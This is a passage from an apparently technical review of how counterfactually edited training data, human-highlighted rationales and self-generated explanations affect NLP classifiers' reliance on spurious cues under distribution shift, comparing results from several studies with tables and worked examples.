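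The model also predicts the effect of adding noise to unedited data. Adding noise of variance 1 to $x_2$ changes the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 0.6 and 0.2 to about 0.63 and 0.13, and as the noise grows without limit, the weights approach 0.67 and 0. Replacing the words that workers left alone with random ones should therefore help a classifier on new kinds of text, while replacing the "marked" words, which workers had edited to flip the review's label, should hurt it. Kaushik and colleagues tested this on 1,700 unedited film reviews, repeating each experiment five times.

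| Training reviews (accuracy in %) | Film | Amazon | Yelp | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: intact | 87.8 | 73.2 | 79.9 | 62.5 |
| Linear: marked words replaced | 76.7 | 46.5 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| Linear: unmarked words replaced | 78.0 | 76.9 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| BERT: intact | 87.4 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 76.4 |
| BERT: marked words replaced | 69.0 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 52.6 |
| BERT: unmarked words replaced | 71.3 | 61.8 | 70.1 | 58.7 |

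(The 87.8% for the intact linear model doesn't match the 80.0% that the same paper gives elsewhere for a linear model and this training set.)

When noise replaced the unmarked words, the linear model lost about 10 points of accuracy on film reviews but gained 1.5 to 4 points on every other collection, as the theory predicts. BERT lost accuracy on all four collections. Replacing only 20% of the unmarked words raised BERT's accuracy by 2.7 points on Amazon and 1.6 on Yelp, but didn't help on tweets. BERT was pretrained on natural sentences, so it may do poorly with reviews made mostly of random words.

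The results for entailment pairs are less favourable. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on pairs from SNLI, a collection based on photo captions, and tested it on MNLI, which draws on ten other sources of text. Where the numbers of marked and unmarked words were similar, replacing the marked words lowered accuracy on one half of MNLI from 74.1% to 54.6%, and replacing the unmarked ones lowered it to 61.9%. The marked words mattered more, but according to the theory, replacing the unmarked ones should have raised accuracy. Either the random words disrupted BERT's predictions again or the unmarked words included valid cues.

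Words chosen by a program didn't show the same contrast. When the researchers used a network's attention weights to choose which words to mark, replacing the marked words lowered the linear model's accuracy on Yelp to 75.9%, and replacing the others lowered it to 74.4%. This suggests that the human edits separated two kinds of words that the attention weights mixed together.

The most direct evidence is a comparison on new kinds of text, with 3,400 training reviews in every row.

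| Training reviews (accuracy in %) | Amazon | Yelp | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: plain | 74.5 | 81.9 | 63.1 |
| Linear: half edited by people | 79.3 | 85.6 | 66.8 |
| BERT: plain | 80.0 | 84.3 | 72.6 |
| BERT: half edited by people | 83.3 | 86.6 | 82.8 |
| BERT: half edited by a 2017 style-transfer program | 78.4 | 84.7 | 79.2 |

Edited data also gave better results with the two other classifiers tested, so it came out ahead in all twelve comparisons, by 1.7 to 10.2 points. The test data were independent and each side was capped at 3,400 training reviews, but the comparison did not equalize production time, and the rewrites took far longer to produce.

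The 10-point gain on tweets also somewhat overstates the benefit of counterfactual data, because part of it comes from additional plain film reviews making BERT worse at tweets. BERT classified 76.4% of tweets correctly after training on 1,700 plain reviews, but only 72.6% after training on 3,400. Lu and colleagues later found that adding human rewrites to 1,707 reviews did not noticeably help on any of their four other collections.

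### No gain on inference

Huang and colleagues ran the corresponding test for entailment. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three training sets: 1,700 plain SNLI pairs, 8,300 pairs made up of those 1,700 and their edited versions, and 8,300 plain SNLI pairs. They sampled the last set five times and trained 20 models in each round, with different random seeds and settings.

On MNLI, the median model trained on edited data was no better than the median model trained on the same amount of plain data. Both did better than the models trained on 1,700 pairs. Comparing the edited data only with the 1,700 pairs would therefore have made the benefit of more data look like a benefit of editing.

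Huang and colleagues suggest that the variety of language in each set explains the pattern. The 1,700 pairs contain 21,500 different sequences of four words, the edited set 42,500 and the large plain set 60,200. An edit repeats most of its original, so it adds less new language than a new example does. Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the finding that adding edits is better than adding nothing but no better than adding new pairs.

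The comparison also included artificial test sets, each aimed at a particular weakness. Results were similar on most of them. The exception was a test that appends "and false is not true" to the second text of each pair, which adds a negation without changing the correct label. On this test, adding the edited examples to the training data made models do worse than training on only the 1,700 original pairs.

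### Valid cues that no editor touches

A minimal edit can leave valid evidence in place. In the invented set of 100 film reviews, suppose the word "slow" appears in 30 of the 50 negative reviews and 5 of the 50 positive ones. Slowness is a fair reason to dislike a film, but suppose editors always leave "slow" in place because they can reverse the verdict by changing other words, such as "mind numbing" to "captivating".

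| Reviews containing "slow" | Negative | Positive | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 30 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Flipped versions | 5 | 30 | 0.14 |
| Both together | 35 | 35 | 0.50 |

Like "horror", "slow" no longer predicts the label on its own. The counts are the same whether editors left a word because it was irrelevant or because they didn't need to change it. If the editors had removed "slow" from 12 of the 30 negative reviews and 2 of the 5 positive ones, the combined set would contain it in 33 negative and 23 positive reviews, and it would keep some of its predictive value. So it helps that different workers tend to edit different places.

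Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, work out when this loss outweighs the benefit. In their linear model, the spurious cue is as strong as all the valid cues together, and editors change only some of the valid cues, which carry a share $m$ of the valid signal. The error is the average squared difference from the predictions of a model that uses all the valid cues and nothing else, on test data where the spurious cue is unrelated to the label. Under their assumptions, the error is 1/6 for plain data, and for edited data it is

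$$\frac{1-m}{2(1+m)}$$

Editing every valid cue ($m = 1$) removes the error. Editing a quarter of the signal gives an error of 0.3, almost twice that of plain data. By this formula, edits do harm whenever $m$ is below 0.5. (The paper gives the threshold as about 0.77, which doesn't follow from its stated assumptions, but the lesson is the same.)

They then looked for the effect in real data by sorting the crowdworkers' SNLI edits by type. Each training set had 1,400 examples. The baseline had only original pairs, and each of the others had 700 original pairs and 700 edits of one type. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on other edited pairs, with a column for each type of edit in the test set.

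| Training data (accuracy in %) | Single words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| Edits replacing single words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 | 69.9 |
| Edits inserting words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 | 66.3 |
| Edits replacing phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 | 71.3 |

Training on one type of edit improved performance on that type and mostly hurt it on others. A model trained on insertions scored 14 points below the baseline on test edits that changed a negation. Training on phrase replacements worked better on unfamiliar types, probably because the category is broad enough to overlap with them. The losses occurred even though the test pairs came from the same editors as the training edits, which should have favoured edited data.

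The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, where only 683 of 9,427 training examples were edits. Training on negation edits lowered accuracy on two other types of edit by 2 to 3 points, but training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type Joshi and He tested.

On new kinds of text, the variety of edits mattered more than the number of edited examples. With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as the set included more types of edit. Adding more edited data of the usual mixture beat using plain data only below about 2,000 examples, and did worse above that. Classifiers trained on BoolQ did about as well on MultiRC reading-comprehension questions with 1,000 edited examples as with 1,000 plain ones, and more edited data made them worse.

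The strength of the classifier mattered too. On MNLI, BERT scored about the same with edited data (60.2%) as with plain data (59.7%). RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored lower with edited data (70.0%) than with plain data (73.8%). Joshi and He argue that a better pretrained model already learns rare valid cues from plain examples, so it can lose more accuracy when edits cancel those cues.

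### How edits can strengthen a spurious cue

Editors also have habits, and a habit that goes with one label creates a correlation. Suppose a set has 50 contradictions and 50 entailments, and "not" appears in 15 of the contradictions and 5 of the entailments, so 75% of the pairs with "not" are contradictions. Workers then edit every pair to flip its label. They insert "not" into 20 of the entailments, because that is the easiest way to make a true sentence false, and leave the 5 existing uses alone. They delete "not" from 12 of the 15 contradictions that contain it. The originals and edits together have "not" in 40 contradictions and 8 entailments, so 83% of the pairs with "not" are now contradictions.

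Joshi and He found that contradictions made up a high share of SNLI pairs with a negation in the second text, and an even higher share in the data crowdworkers had edited. On Huang and colleagues' negation test, accuracy was 57.5% after training on the plain data and 49.6% after training on the edited data. On real MNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% with plain data and 55.7% with edited data (standard deviations were about 4 points).

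The edits had a similar effect on shared words. Among pairs where the first text contains more than 90% of the words in the second, entailment was more common in the edited data than in the plain data. This difference had no visible effect on HANS, where classifiers trained on either kind of data got fewer than 10% of the misleading pairs right.

### Trying to recover the unused cues

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the loss of unedited cues "myopia" and try to correct it during training. They first compare each classifier's weights with those of an ideal classifier that uses only valid cues. Let $e$, $u$ and $r$ be the squared weights that belong to the edited valid cues, the unedited valid cues and the spurious cues. The cosine similarity to the ideal, which is 1 for a perfect match,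 is

$$\cos\theta_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r/(e+u)}}, \qquad \cos\theta_{\text{edited}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + u/e}}$$

If editors reach three of the four valid cues, so that $e$ is 3 and $u$ is 1, and $r$ is 2, plain data scores 0.82 and edited data 0.87. If they reach only two, so that $e$ and $u$ are both 2, edited data falls to 0.71 while plain data stays at 0.82. Fan and colleagues think this explains why edits work better for sentiment, which depends on relatively few kinds of cue, than for entailment, where almost any word can decide the label. This is plausible, but they don't count the cues in either task.

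Their training method, ECF, adds two penalties to the usual loss:

1. The first treats the original and edited texts as two environments and penalises the classifier if rescaling its outputs would improve its predictions in either one. The purpose is to favour cues that work the same way in both.
2. The second splits the classifier's internal representation of a text into a part that affects the prediction and a part that doesn't. It penalises differences in the second part between an original and its edited version.

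For sentiment, BERT's average accuracy across SST-2, Amazon and Yelp was 85.4% with only the original film reviews, 88.4% with human edits added and 90.1% with ECF. RoBERTa scored 90.3%, 91.6% and 93.0%, in the same order. For entailment, tested on MNLI, BERT scored 54.3%, 63.5% and 64.7%, and RoBERTa scored 67.9%, 71.0% and 72.7%.

The baselines in these figures had fewer examples, so the first step in each series partly reflects the larger amount of data. The second step is a fair test of ECF because the data stay the same. In a separate check with equal numbers of examples, Fan and colleagues report that edited data generally performed better, even for BERT and RoBERTa on entailment. This contradicts Huang and colleagues, whose result is based on 20 runs per round and five samples of plain data. Huang and colleagues' result deserves more weight because Fan and colleagues do not report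 how much their results vary between runs.

It's also doubtful that ECF recovers words like "slow". In the invented set, "slow" appears in negative original reviews and in their positive flipped versions, so the first penalty would discourage the classifier from using it, as it does with "horror". ECF might instead help by making the classifier less dependent on the details of particular edits.

Fan and colleagues do give examples of how edited data can make a model worse, but only five, all hand-picked. In one, an SST-2 review calls a film "predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". RoBERTa trained on plain data gave the review a 99% probability of being positive, while RoBERTa trained on edited data narrowly classified it as negative, and ECF corrected the mistake. Editors who swap single words seldom change a sentence's structure, so edited data can also cancel structure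 as a cue.

*PairCFR* (2024) also keeps the human edits but changes the training procedure. It uses contrastive learning, which compares the representations of texts with the same and different labels.

### Edits by people and by models

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, training on edits made by earlier programs often gave worse results than training on the original reviews alone. RoBERTa averaged 90.3% on the three review collections when trained only on the original reviews, but 81.6% with edited data from one program and 83.8% with edited data from another. ECF raised these averages to 87.5% and 88.8%, still below 90.3%. With edits made by people, RoBERTa averaged 91.6% without ECF.

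Better text generators have narrowed the gap, at least for sentiment. Howard and colleagues report that training on their program's larger edits worked better than training on crowdworkers' edits for most collections from other sources. The crowdworkers' edits still worked better for test reviews that crowdworkers had edited, which Howard and colleagues think may be because the training and test data were similar. Edited test sets are again a problem, since using them alone would have hidden the program's advantage.

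*People Make Better Edits* (2023) compares human edits with language models' edits for detecting harmful language and finds the human edits better. Harmful language may be harder to edit well than film reviews, because whether a comment is harmful can depend on who says it to whom.

*Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) tests edits from Llama 2 models with tiny training sets. Adding edits from the 70-billion-parameter chat model to the ten-shot training set raised accuracy from 66.9% to 84.0% on SST-2, from 57.1% to 63.0% on longer film reviews and from 38.8% to 44.5% on SNLI. Edits from the version without chat training lowered accuracy on the longer reviews to 52.2%. The baseline had no additional examples, and the test data came from the same source as the training data. The gains therefore show that edits can make up for a lack of data, but they show little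 about whether edits help under distribution shift.

*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) reports tests on six other review collections. RoBERTa trained with 1,000 PolyJuice edits of SST-2 examples had error rates comparable to those of models trained on 3,400 examples from each collection. This is encouraging because it took so few examples, but it doesn't show whether 1,000 more unedited SST-2 examples would have done as well.

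A December 2025 experiment uses more recent language models and tries to avoid the crowdworkers' bad habits. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, starts from ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model, after ordinary training on about 550,000 SNLI pairs. The method has four steps:

1. Score every two-word phrase $w$ in the second texts by how strongly it goes with a label $l$, using $\log(\text{count}(w,l)) \times \log(P(l \mid w)/P(l))$. The top phrase for contradiction is "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times and always with that label.
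2. Have GPT-5 mini change the first text of pairs that contain such phrases, so that a different label applies. The second text stays the same.
3. Keep an edit only if GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both approve it.
4. Continue training on 14,631 of these pairs, their edited versions and 29,262 other SNLI pairs, which the program redraws in each round so that the model doesn't forget the original task.

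The second text never changes, so the edits can't add "not" to it, and exactly half of the test pairs that contain "nobody is" are contradictions. This removes the kind of bias that Joshi and He found in the crowdworkers' edits. GPT-5 mini's edits could still create new patterns in the first texts, where it added words such as "alone" and "inside" to make the second text false.

Román Jaimes measured consistency, the share of cases in which the model gets both the original and its edited version right. Consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. Without the 29,262 plain pairs in training, consistency was the same but SNLI accuracy fell to 84.1%, so including them helped preserve accuracy on ordinary pairs.

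Consistency is a good way to detect a classifier that reads only the second text, since such a classifier can never get both versions right. But the same program produced both the training edits and the test edits. The experiment didn't test the model on MNLI or any other independent source, or compare it with a model trained further on the same number of plain pairs. It shows that a small model can learn to handle GPT-5 mini's edits, but not that training on them generalises better than standard training.

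### The results side by side

| Study and task | Baseline | Shift | Outcome with edited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues: sentiment | Plain data, equal size | Film reviews to Amazon, Yelp and tweets | Linear +3.7 to +4.8 points; BERT +2.3 to +10.2 |
| Huang and colleagues: entailment | Plain data, equal size | SNLI to MNLI; added negations | RoBERTa: no gain on MNLI, worse with negations |
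| Joshi and He: entailment | Plain data | SNLI to MNLI | BERT +0.5; RoBERTa −3.8 |
| Joshi and He: yes-or-no questions | Plain data, equal size | BoolQ to MultiRC | RoBERTa: no gain, then worse as the data grow |
| Fan and colleagues: sentiment | Originals only, fewer examples | Film reviews to SST-2, Amazon and Yelp | BERT +3.0, or +4.7 with ECF; RoBERTa +1.3, or +2.7 |
| Fan and colleagues: entailment | Originals only, fewer examples | SNLI to MNLI | BERT +9.2, or +10.4 with ECF; RoBERTa +3.1, or +4.8 |
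| Román Jaimes: entailment | Model before further training | SNLI to edited SNLI pairs | ELECTRA-Small: consistency +17.5, ordinary accuracy −1.0 |

The larger gains on entailment all come from comparisons where the baseline had fewer training examples or the test set consisted of edited pairs. On sentiment, counterfactual data improves results even when the training sets are the same size, though the gain may be smaller for stronger classifiers.

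None of the studies in the table compares training sets of equal measured cost. For human edits to film reviews, plain data would probably do better in such a comparison than it does in the table, because a developer could collect many rated reviews in the time it takes to rewrite one. Language models have made edits much cheaper, but they can also label or write ordinary examples at a similar price. The fair baseline for GPT-5 mini's 14,631 edits would therefore be about as many new pairs from GPT-5 mini, preferably on subjects that SNLI's photo captions don't cover.

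## Training on the reasons without writing new examples

To flip a review's label, an editor has to find the words that justify it and then replace them. Highlighting requires only the first step, so it is quicker and can't produce a failed edit. If a classifier can learn directly from the highlights, the rewriting may be unnecessary.

If annotators highlighted the words that support each label, a developer can penalise a classifier for attending to other words. If they wrote free-text reasons, a developer can train a language model to write a reason with each label. Both methods need the annotators' reasons only during training.

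### Penalising attention to unmarked words

In each layer, BERT and similar models use attention to update each word's representation with a weighted average of information from the whole text, using weights that add up to 1. BERT adds a special token to the text and predicts the label from its final representation, so developers who supervise attention usually supervise that token's attention weights.

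Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, write the combined training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the usual penalty for a wrong label, $\mathcal{L}_r$ measures how far the model's attention is from the annotator's highlight, and $\lambda$ sets how much this second penalty counts. One choice for $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the mean squared difference over the $n$ tokens of the text:

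$$\mathcal{L}_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(a^p_t - a^h_t\big)^2$$

The model's attention to token $t$ is $a^p_t$, and $a^h_t$ is the attention it should pay according to the highlight.

Suppose a classifier reads "a mind numbing horror film" and gives "horror" 0.55 of its attention, "numbing" 0.2, "mind" and "film" 0.1 each, and "a" 0.05. The annotator highlighted "mind numbing", so the target is 0.5 for each of those words and 0 for the others. $\mathcal{L}_r$ is 0.113, and the classifier can lower it by shifting attention from "horror" to "mind numbing", even if it already predicts the right label. In a review of 300 words, the same mismatch would give 0.0019, and with $\lambda = 1$ it would hardly affect training. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ varied greatly with the loss function and dataset size, so the developer has to tune it for each task.

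Attention only shows where a model reads from, though. By the last layer, the representation of "numbing" may already contain information about "horror" from earlier layers, so a classifier could satisfy the penalty and still use the genre. Developers can instead penalise attributions, which estimate each word's contribution to the output. For example, they can compute how much the output would change if a word's representation changed slightly, and penalise this sensitivity for unmarked words. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, cite computer-vision experiments in which a penalty of this kind improved accuracy on data from new sources. The evidence for text is weaker. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, Brihi Joshi and colleagues (2022) tested both attributions and attention, and found significant out-of-distribution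 gains with only one of the loss functions they tried, the mean absolute difference.

### Highlights help with sentiment but not with inference

Katakkar and colleagues trained BERT and ELECTRA on 1,200 film reviews with the highlights that Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko collected in 2007. They compared ordinary training with two designs that use highlights without an attention penalty. In the tagging design, one network predicts both the label and the words an annotator would highlight. In the extraction design, one network selects words and a separate classifier predicts the label from those words alone.

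| Accuracy (%) | BERT, labels only | BERT, tagging | BERT, extraction | ELECTRA, labels only | ELECTRA, tagging | ELECTRA, extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, same source | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| SST-2 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| Amazon | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Yelp | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| Tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |

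Extraction raised accuracy on Amazon and Yelp reviews by 5 to 16 points, but lowered it slightly on tweets. The gains from tagging were smaller, and most were within the variation between runs, which reached 5.7 points for the plain models. Extraction plausibly has the larger effect because a classifier can't use the word "horror" if it never receives it.

Highlights for a quarter of the reviews were enough. With tagging, BERT then scored 85.3% on Amazon and 77.8% on tweets, which is better than with highlights for all of them. (Katakkar and colleagues report gains of about 6 points on both Amazon and Yelp for both models at this share, but their own results for BERT on Yelp are 86.8% without highlights and 86.9% with them.)

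They also tested Zaidan and colleagues' margin constraint on a linear classifier. Trained on 300 highlighted reviews, it classified 65.9% of Amazon reviews and 72.0% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 50.9% and 55.7% after training on 1,200 reviews without highlights. This is close to the equal-cost comparison that most studies lack, since highlighting 300 reviews might well cost less than collecting 900 more. But the plain classifier was a weak baseline, because it was at chance on Amazon, where Kaushik and colleagues' linear classifier did far better with 1,700 plain reviews.

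Highlights didn't help with natural language inference when Katakkar and colleagues trained models on 6,318 SNLI pairs and tested them on MNLI. Tagging lowered ELECTRA's F1 on one half of MNLI from 86.5 to 81.9 and BERT's from 69.7 to 68.1. ELECTRA did slightly better with 1,500 pairs without highlights (82.8) than with all 6,318 highlighted pairs.

They suggest that the difference lies in which words were highlighted. Annotators marked 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, but 80% of those in the inference pairs. "Amazing" is praise in almost any review, whereas "dog" can support entailment in one pair and contradiction in the next, so highlighting it teaches the model little.

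The inference highlights may also have strengthened a shortcut. Katakkar and colleagues measured the overlap between the two texts of each pair as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both. The overlap averaged 0.25 in entailments and 0.16 in contradictions for the full texts, compared with 0.30 and 0.09 for the highlighted words alone. A model that learns from these highlights therefore gets a clearer signal that shared words mean entailment, the shortcut that HANS was designed to detect.

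Counterfactual data also helped with sentiment but not with inference when the training sets were the same size. But Katakkar and colleagues used rewritten examples only as test sets and never trained a model on them, so their results don't show which method is better. As a rough guide, Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on data in which half the examples were rewritten. BERT with tagging scored within a point of that model on Amazon and Yelp, but almost 10 points lower on tweets. The two experiments used different training reviews, so the gap on tweets may have little to do with the rewrites.

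In a conflicting result on inference, Joe Stacey, Yonatan Belinkov and Marek Rei found that supervising attention with human highlights improved accuracy on both SNLI and MNLI. Katakkar and colleagues think the results may differ because the methods were different, but they didn't test that.

### Would random words do as well?

Adding any second task or penalty to training can prevent a model from memorising a small dataset, regardless of which words are highlighted. To check for this effect, Herrewijnen and colleagues replaced each highlight with an equal number of random words from the same text, outside the original highlight where possible. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, to classify sentiment, hate speech and stance, and tested them on data from other sources.

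The attention penalty usually improved accuracy on the new sources, mostly when there were only 100 or 200 training examples. But random words often worked as well as human highlights. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, leaving no real pattern to learn, models without the penalty began to memorise the examples after about 100 steps for BERT and 70 for DeBERTa. Models with the penalty did not, and it made little difference whether the words were highlighted or random. Much of the benefit in earlier studies may therefore have come from the noise the penalty adds to training.

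The highlights did matter when there was a strong spurious cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and changed some of them so that sentences in positive reviews ended in exclamation marks and sentences in negative reviews ended in question marks. They then tested the models on unchanged reviews and on reviews with the cue reversed. The table gives F1 scores for BERT with the squared-error penalty, averaged over three runs.

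| Share of training reviews with the cue | 25%: unchanged | 25%: reversed | 50%: unchanged | 50%: reversed | 75%: unchanged | 75%: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Human highlights | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

When 75% of the training reviews contained the altered punctuation, a penalty based on annotators' highlights raised BERT's F1 on unchanged reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while one based on random words had almost no effect. The random words never included the punctuation, so both penalties drew attention away from it, and the advantage of the highlights must have come from directing BERT towards real evidence.

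On the reversed reviews, however, BERT still got nearly everything wrong. Training with highlights helped it judge reviews without the cue, but it kept following the cue when it was there. Larger values of $\lambda$ improved its results on reversed reviews. DeBERTa also did better. With the absolute-error penalty and the cue in 75% of reviews, its F1 on reversed reviews was 0.37 with highlights, 0.20 with random words and 0.05 without a penalty. With the squared-error penalty, highlights gave DeBERTa no advantage over random words.

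The researchers also used SHAP, an attribution method, to estimate which words the models relied on. The penalty changed where the models attended, but the SHAP estimates didn't move closer to the human highlights. This would happen if models can satisfy an attention penalty without changing which words they use, although SHAP may be too crude to detect a change.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tried attention penalties on a wider range of tasks. They trained four small language models on 14 versions of six datasets, which makes 56 combinations. The penalty raised the average F1 in 27 of them, about as many as expected by chance. Only 10 of those improvements were consistent, based on their estimate of the variation across three runs each, and five of the 10 were for BERT.

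When the task was to recognise whether a sentence makes an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage, the penalty multiplied BERT's F1 by 1.14 on topics that weren't in the training data, but by only 1.01 on familiar ones. This result is relevant to distribution shift, but the other three models didn't improve on new topics. Kamp and colleagues didn't run a comparison with random words, so noise could account for some of BERT's gain.

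Sufficiency, meaning how well the highlighted words alone support the label, didn't reliably predict where a penalty helps, though the researchers had hoped it would. The clearest correlation across datasets, for BERT, was in the expected direction but was based on six tasks and wasn't significant ($p = 0.33$). A developer therefore has to try the penalty to find out whether it helps. In the hate-speech data, where several people had highlighted each post, using every word that anyone had marked mostly worked better than using only the words everyone had marked.

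### Training a model to write its reason

A free-text reason has no fixed position in the input, so an attention penalty can't use it. Instead, a developer can fine-tune a language model to produce the reason as part of its answer, which researchers call self-rationalisation. If the model writes the label $y$ before the reason $r$, the training loss for an input $x$ is

$$-\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x, y)$$

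and if it writes the reason first, the loss is

$$-\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, r)$$

If the model generates the label before the reason, the reason cannot affect the label, so any benefit must come from what the model learns by being trained to generate reasons. When the reason comes first, the model generates the label with that reason as part of its input.

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested models that write the label before the reason. They fine-tuned two sizes each of BART, T5 and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters, on human reasons for inference pairs and commonsense questions. The inference training sets had 1,000 to 100,000 pairs.

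The spurious cues were already in the data. In SNLI, for example, "sleeping" goes with contradiction and "outdoors" with entailment. Ross and colleagues built a "hard" test set of 333 pairs in which such cues point to the wrong label. Compared with training on labels alone, training the smaller GPT-2 to write reasons raised its accuracy on this set by 3.6 points with 1,000 training pairs, but lowered it by 1.4 with 50,000. The smaller BART gained 1.4 points with 1,000 pairs, but lost 4.5 with 10,000 and 2.8 with 100,000. The smaller T5 lost accuracy at every training size from 2,500 pairs up. Within each family, the larger model generally gained more accuracy or lost less. Results on commonsense questions were mixed, and most of the improvements on the hard questions were no larger than the noise.

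The content of the reasons also mattered. For the larger BART with 1,000 pairs, real reasons raised accuracy on the hard set by 2.0 points, but reasons shuffled between examples lowered it by 2.5. On commonsense questions, explanations of why the right answer was right raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points, but explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1.

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, to write the reason before the label. For each task, they picked 1,000 training examples in which an irrelevant feature, such as text length or a present-tense verb, always matched the label, then tested the model on ordinary data. The table gives averages over four such cues.

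| Accuracy (%) | No planted cue, labels only | No planted cue, with reasons | Planted cue, labels only | Planted cue, with reasons | Reduction in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE: more plausible sentence | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 1.2 |
| CREAK: true or false claims | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 | 9.1 |
| E-SNLI: entailment or not | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 15.4 |
| SBIC: offensive posts | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 | 6.5 |

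The last column is the headline result, but it slightly overstates the method's benefit. It compares how far each model falls from its own accuracy without the cue, so a model that starts lower has less accuracy to lose. For offensive posts, writing reasons made the drop 6.5 points smaller but left the model only 2.5 points more accurate. For plausible sentences, the drop shrank by 1.2 points and the model was 0.2 points less accurate. CREAK and E-SNLI show gains by either measure, at 10 and 13 points.

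### Why the two studies disagree

The strength of the cue probably explains most of it. Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one cue, based on clusters of similar texts, in E-SNLI. Models trained to write reasons scored 18.6 points higher than models trained on labels alone when the cue matched the label perfectly, and 2.4 points lower when there was no planted cue. Writing reasons helped only when the correlation exceeded 0.8, which means that the cue and the label agree in more than 90% of examples if half of the examples have the cue and half have each label. In the invented set of 100 film reviews, "horror" has a correlation of only 0.6 with negative reviews. Most of the natural cues in Ross and colleagues' data are also far from perfectly correlated with the label, so Ludan and colleagues would also expect little or no benefit in most of those cases.

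The benefit of writing reasons also depends on model size. Across all the cues and tasks, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 by about 7 points and the smallest by less than 2. Without a planted cue, it lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 13 points. The small versions of T5 and BART, which are comparable to the models Ross and colleagues used, didn't become more accurate even with a perfect cue.

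The two studies partly agree at 1,000 examples, the only size Ludan and colleagues used, because BART and GPT-2 also improved at that size. Whether the reason comes before or after the label may also contribute to the difference in results, but neither study tested both orders with the same models and cues.

They do differ on irrelevant reasons. When Ludan and colleagues gave each example a reason written for another example with the same label, GPT-3 still gained 2.9 points on average across CREAK and E-SNLI, compared with 10.3 with the right reasons. At least a quarter of the gain therefore didn't require an explanation of the example itself, though the swapped reasons could still contain hints about the answer because the labels matched. When GPT-3 wrote the reasons itself after seeing the correct label, it gained 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on E-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 with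 human reasons.

### Tests on newer models

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of how well these models perform on new data. They fine-tuned about 700 versions of T5-Large and OLMo-7B to give a label and a reason, and tested them on 19 datasets covering inference, fact-checking and errors in machine-written summaries. OLMo trained on 128 examples per label reached an average F1 of 63.2, nearly matching its score after training on the full dataset.

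That is encouraging about the cost of collecting reasons, but not about their value, since the main comparisons include no model trained on labels alone. The choice of training data had a large effect. With the same number of examples, OLMo averaged 63.2 after training on fact-checking claims with reasons by GPT-3, and 55.7 after training on E-SNLI with reasons by people. An automatic quality score rated the human reasons much higher, so more convincing reasons didn't go with better predictions on new data. (The texts differed as well as the reasons.)

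Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) compared training with reasons to training on labels alone in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*. They used Qwen1.5 chat models, which date from 2024, and 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as reading comprehension and stance detection. A commercial language model wrote the reasons. The table shows the smallest model's average accuracy on five tasks.

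| Training method (0.5 billion parameters) | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4 |
| Label, then reason | 68.1 |
| Reason, then label | 61.3 |
| Labels and reasons as separate examples | 70.5 |
| The same, with separate losses | 77.0 |

Most ways of adding reasons made the model worse. A 7-billion-parameter model that wrote its reason first still averaged 80.0%, compared with about 88.5% for one trained only on labels.

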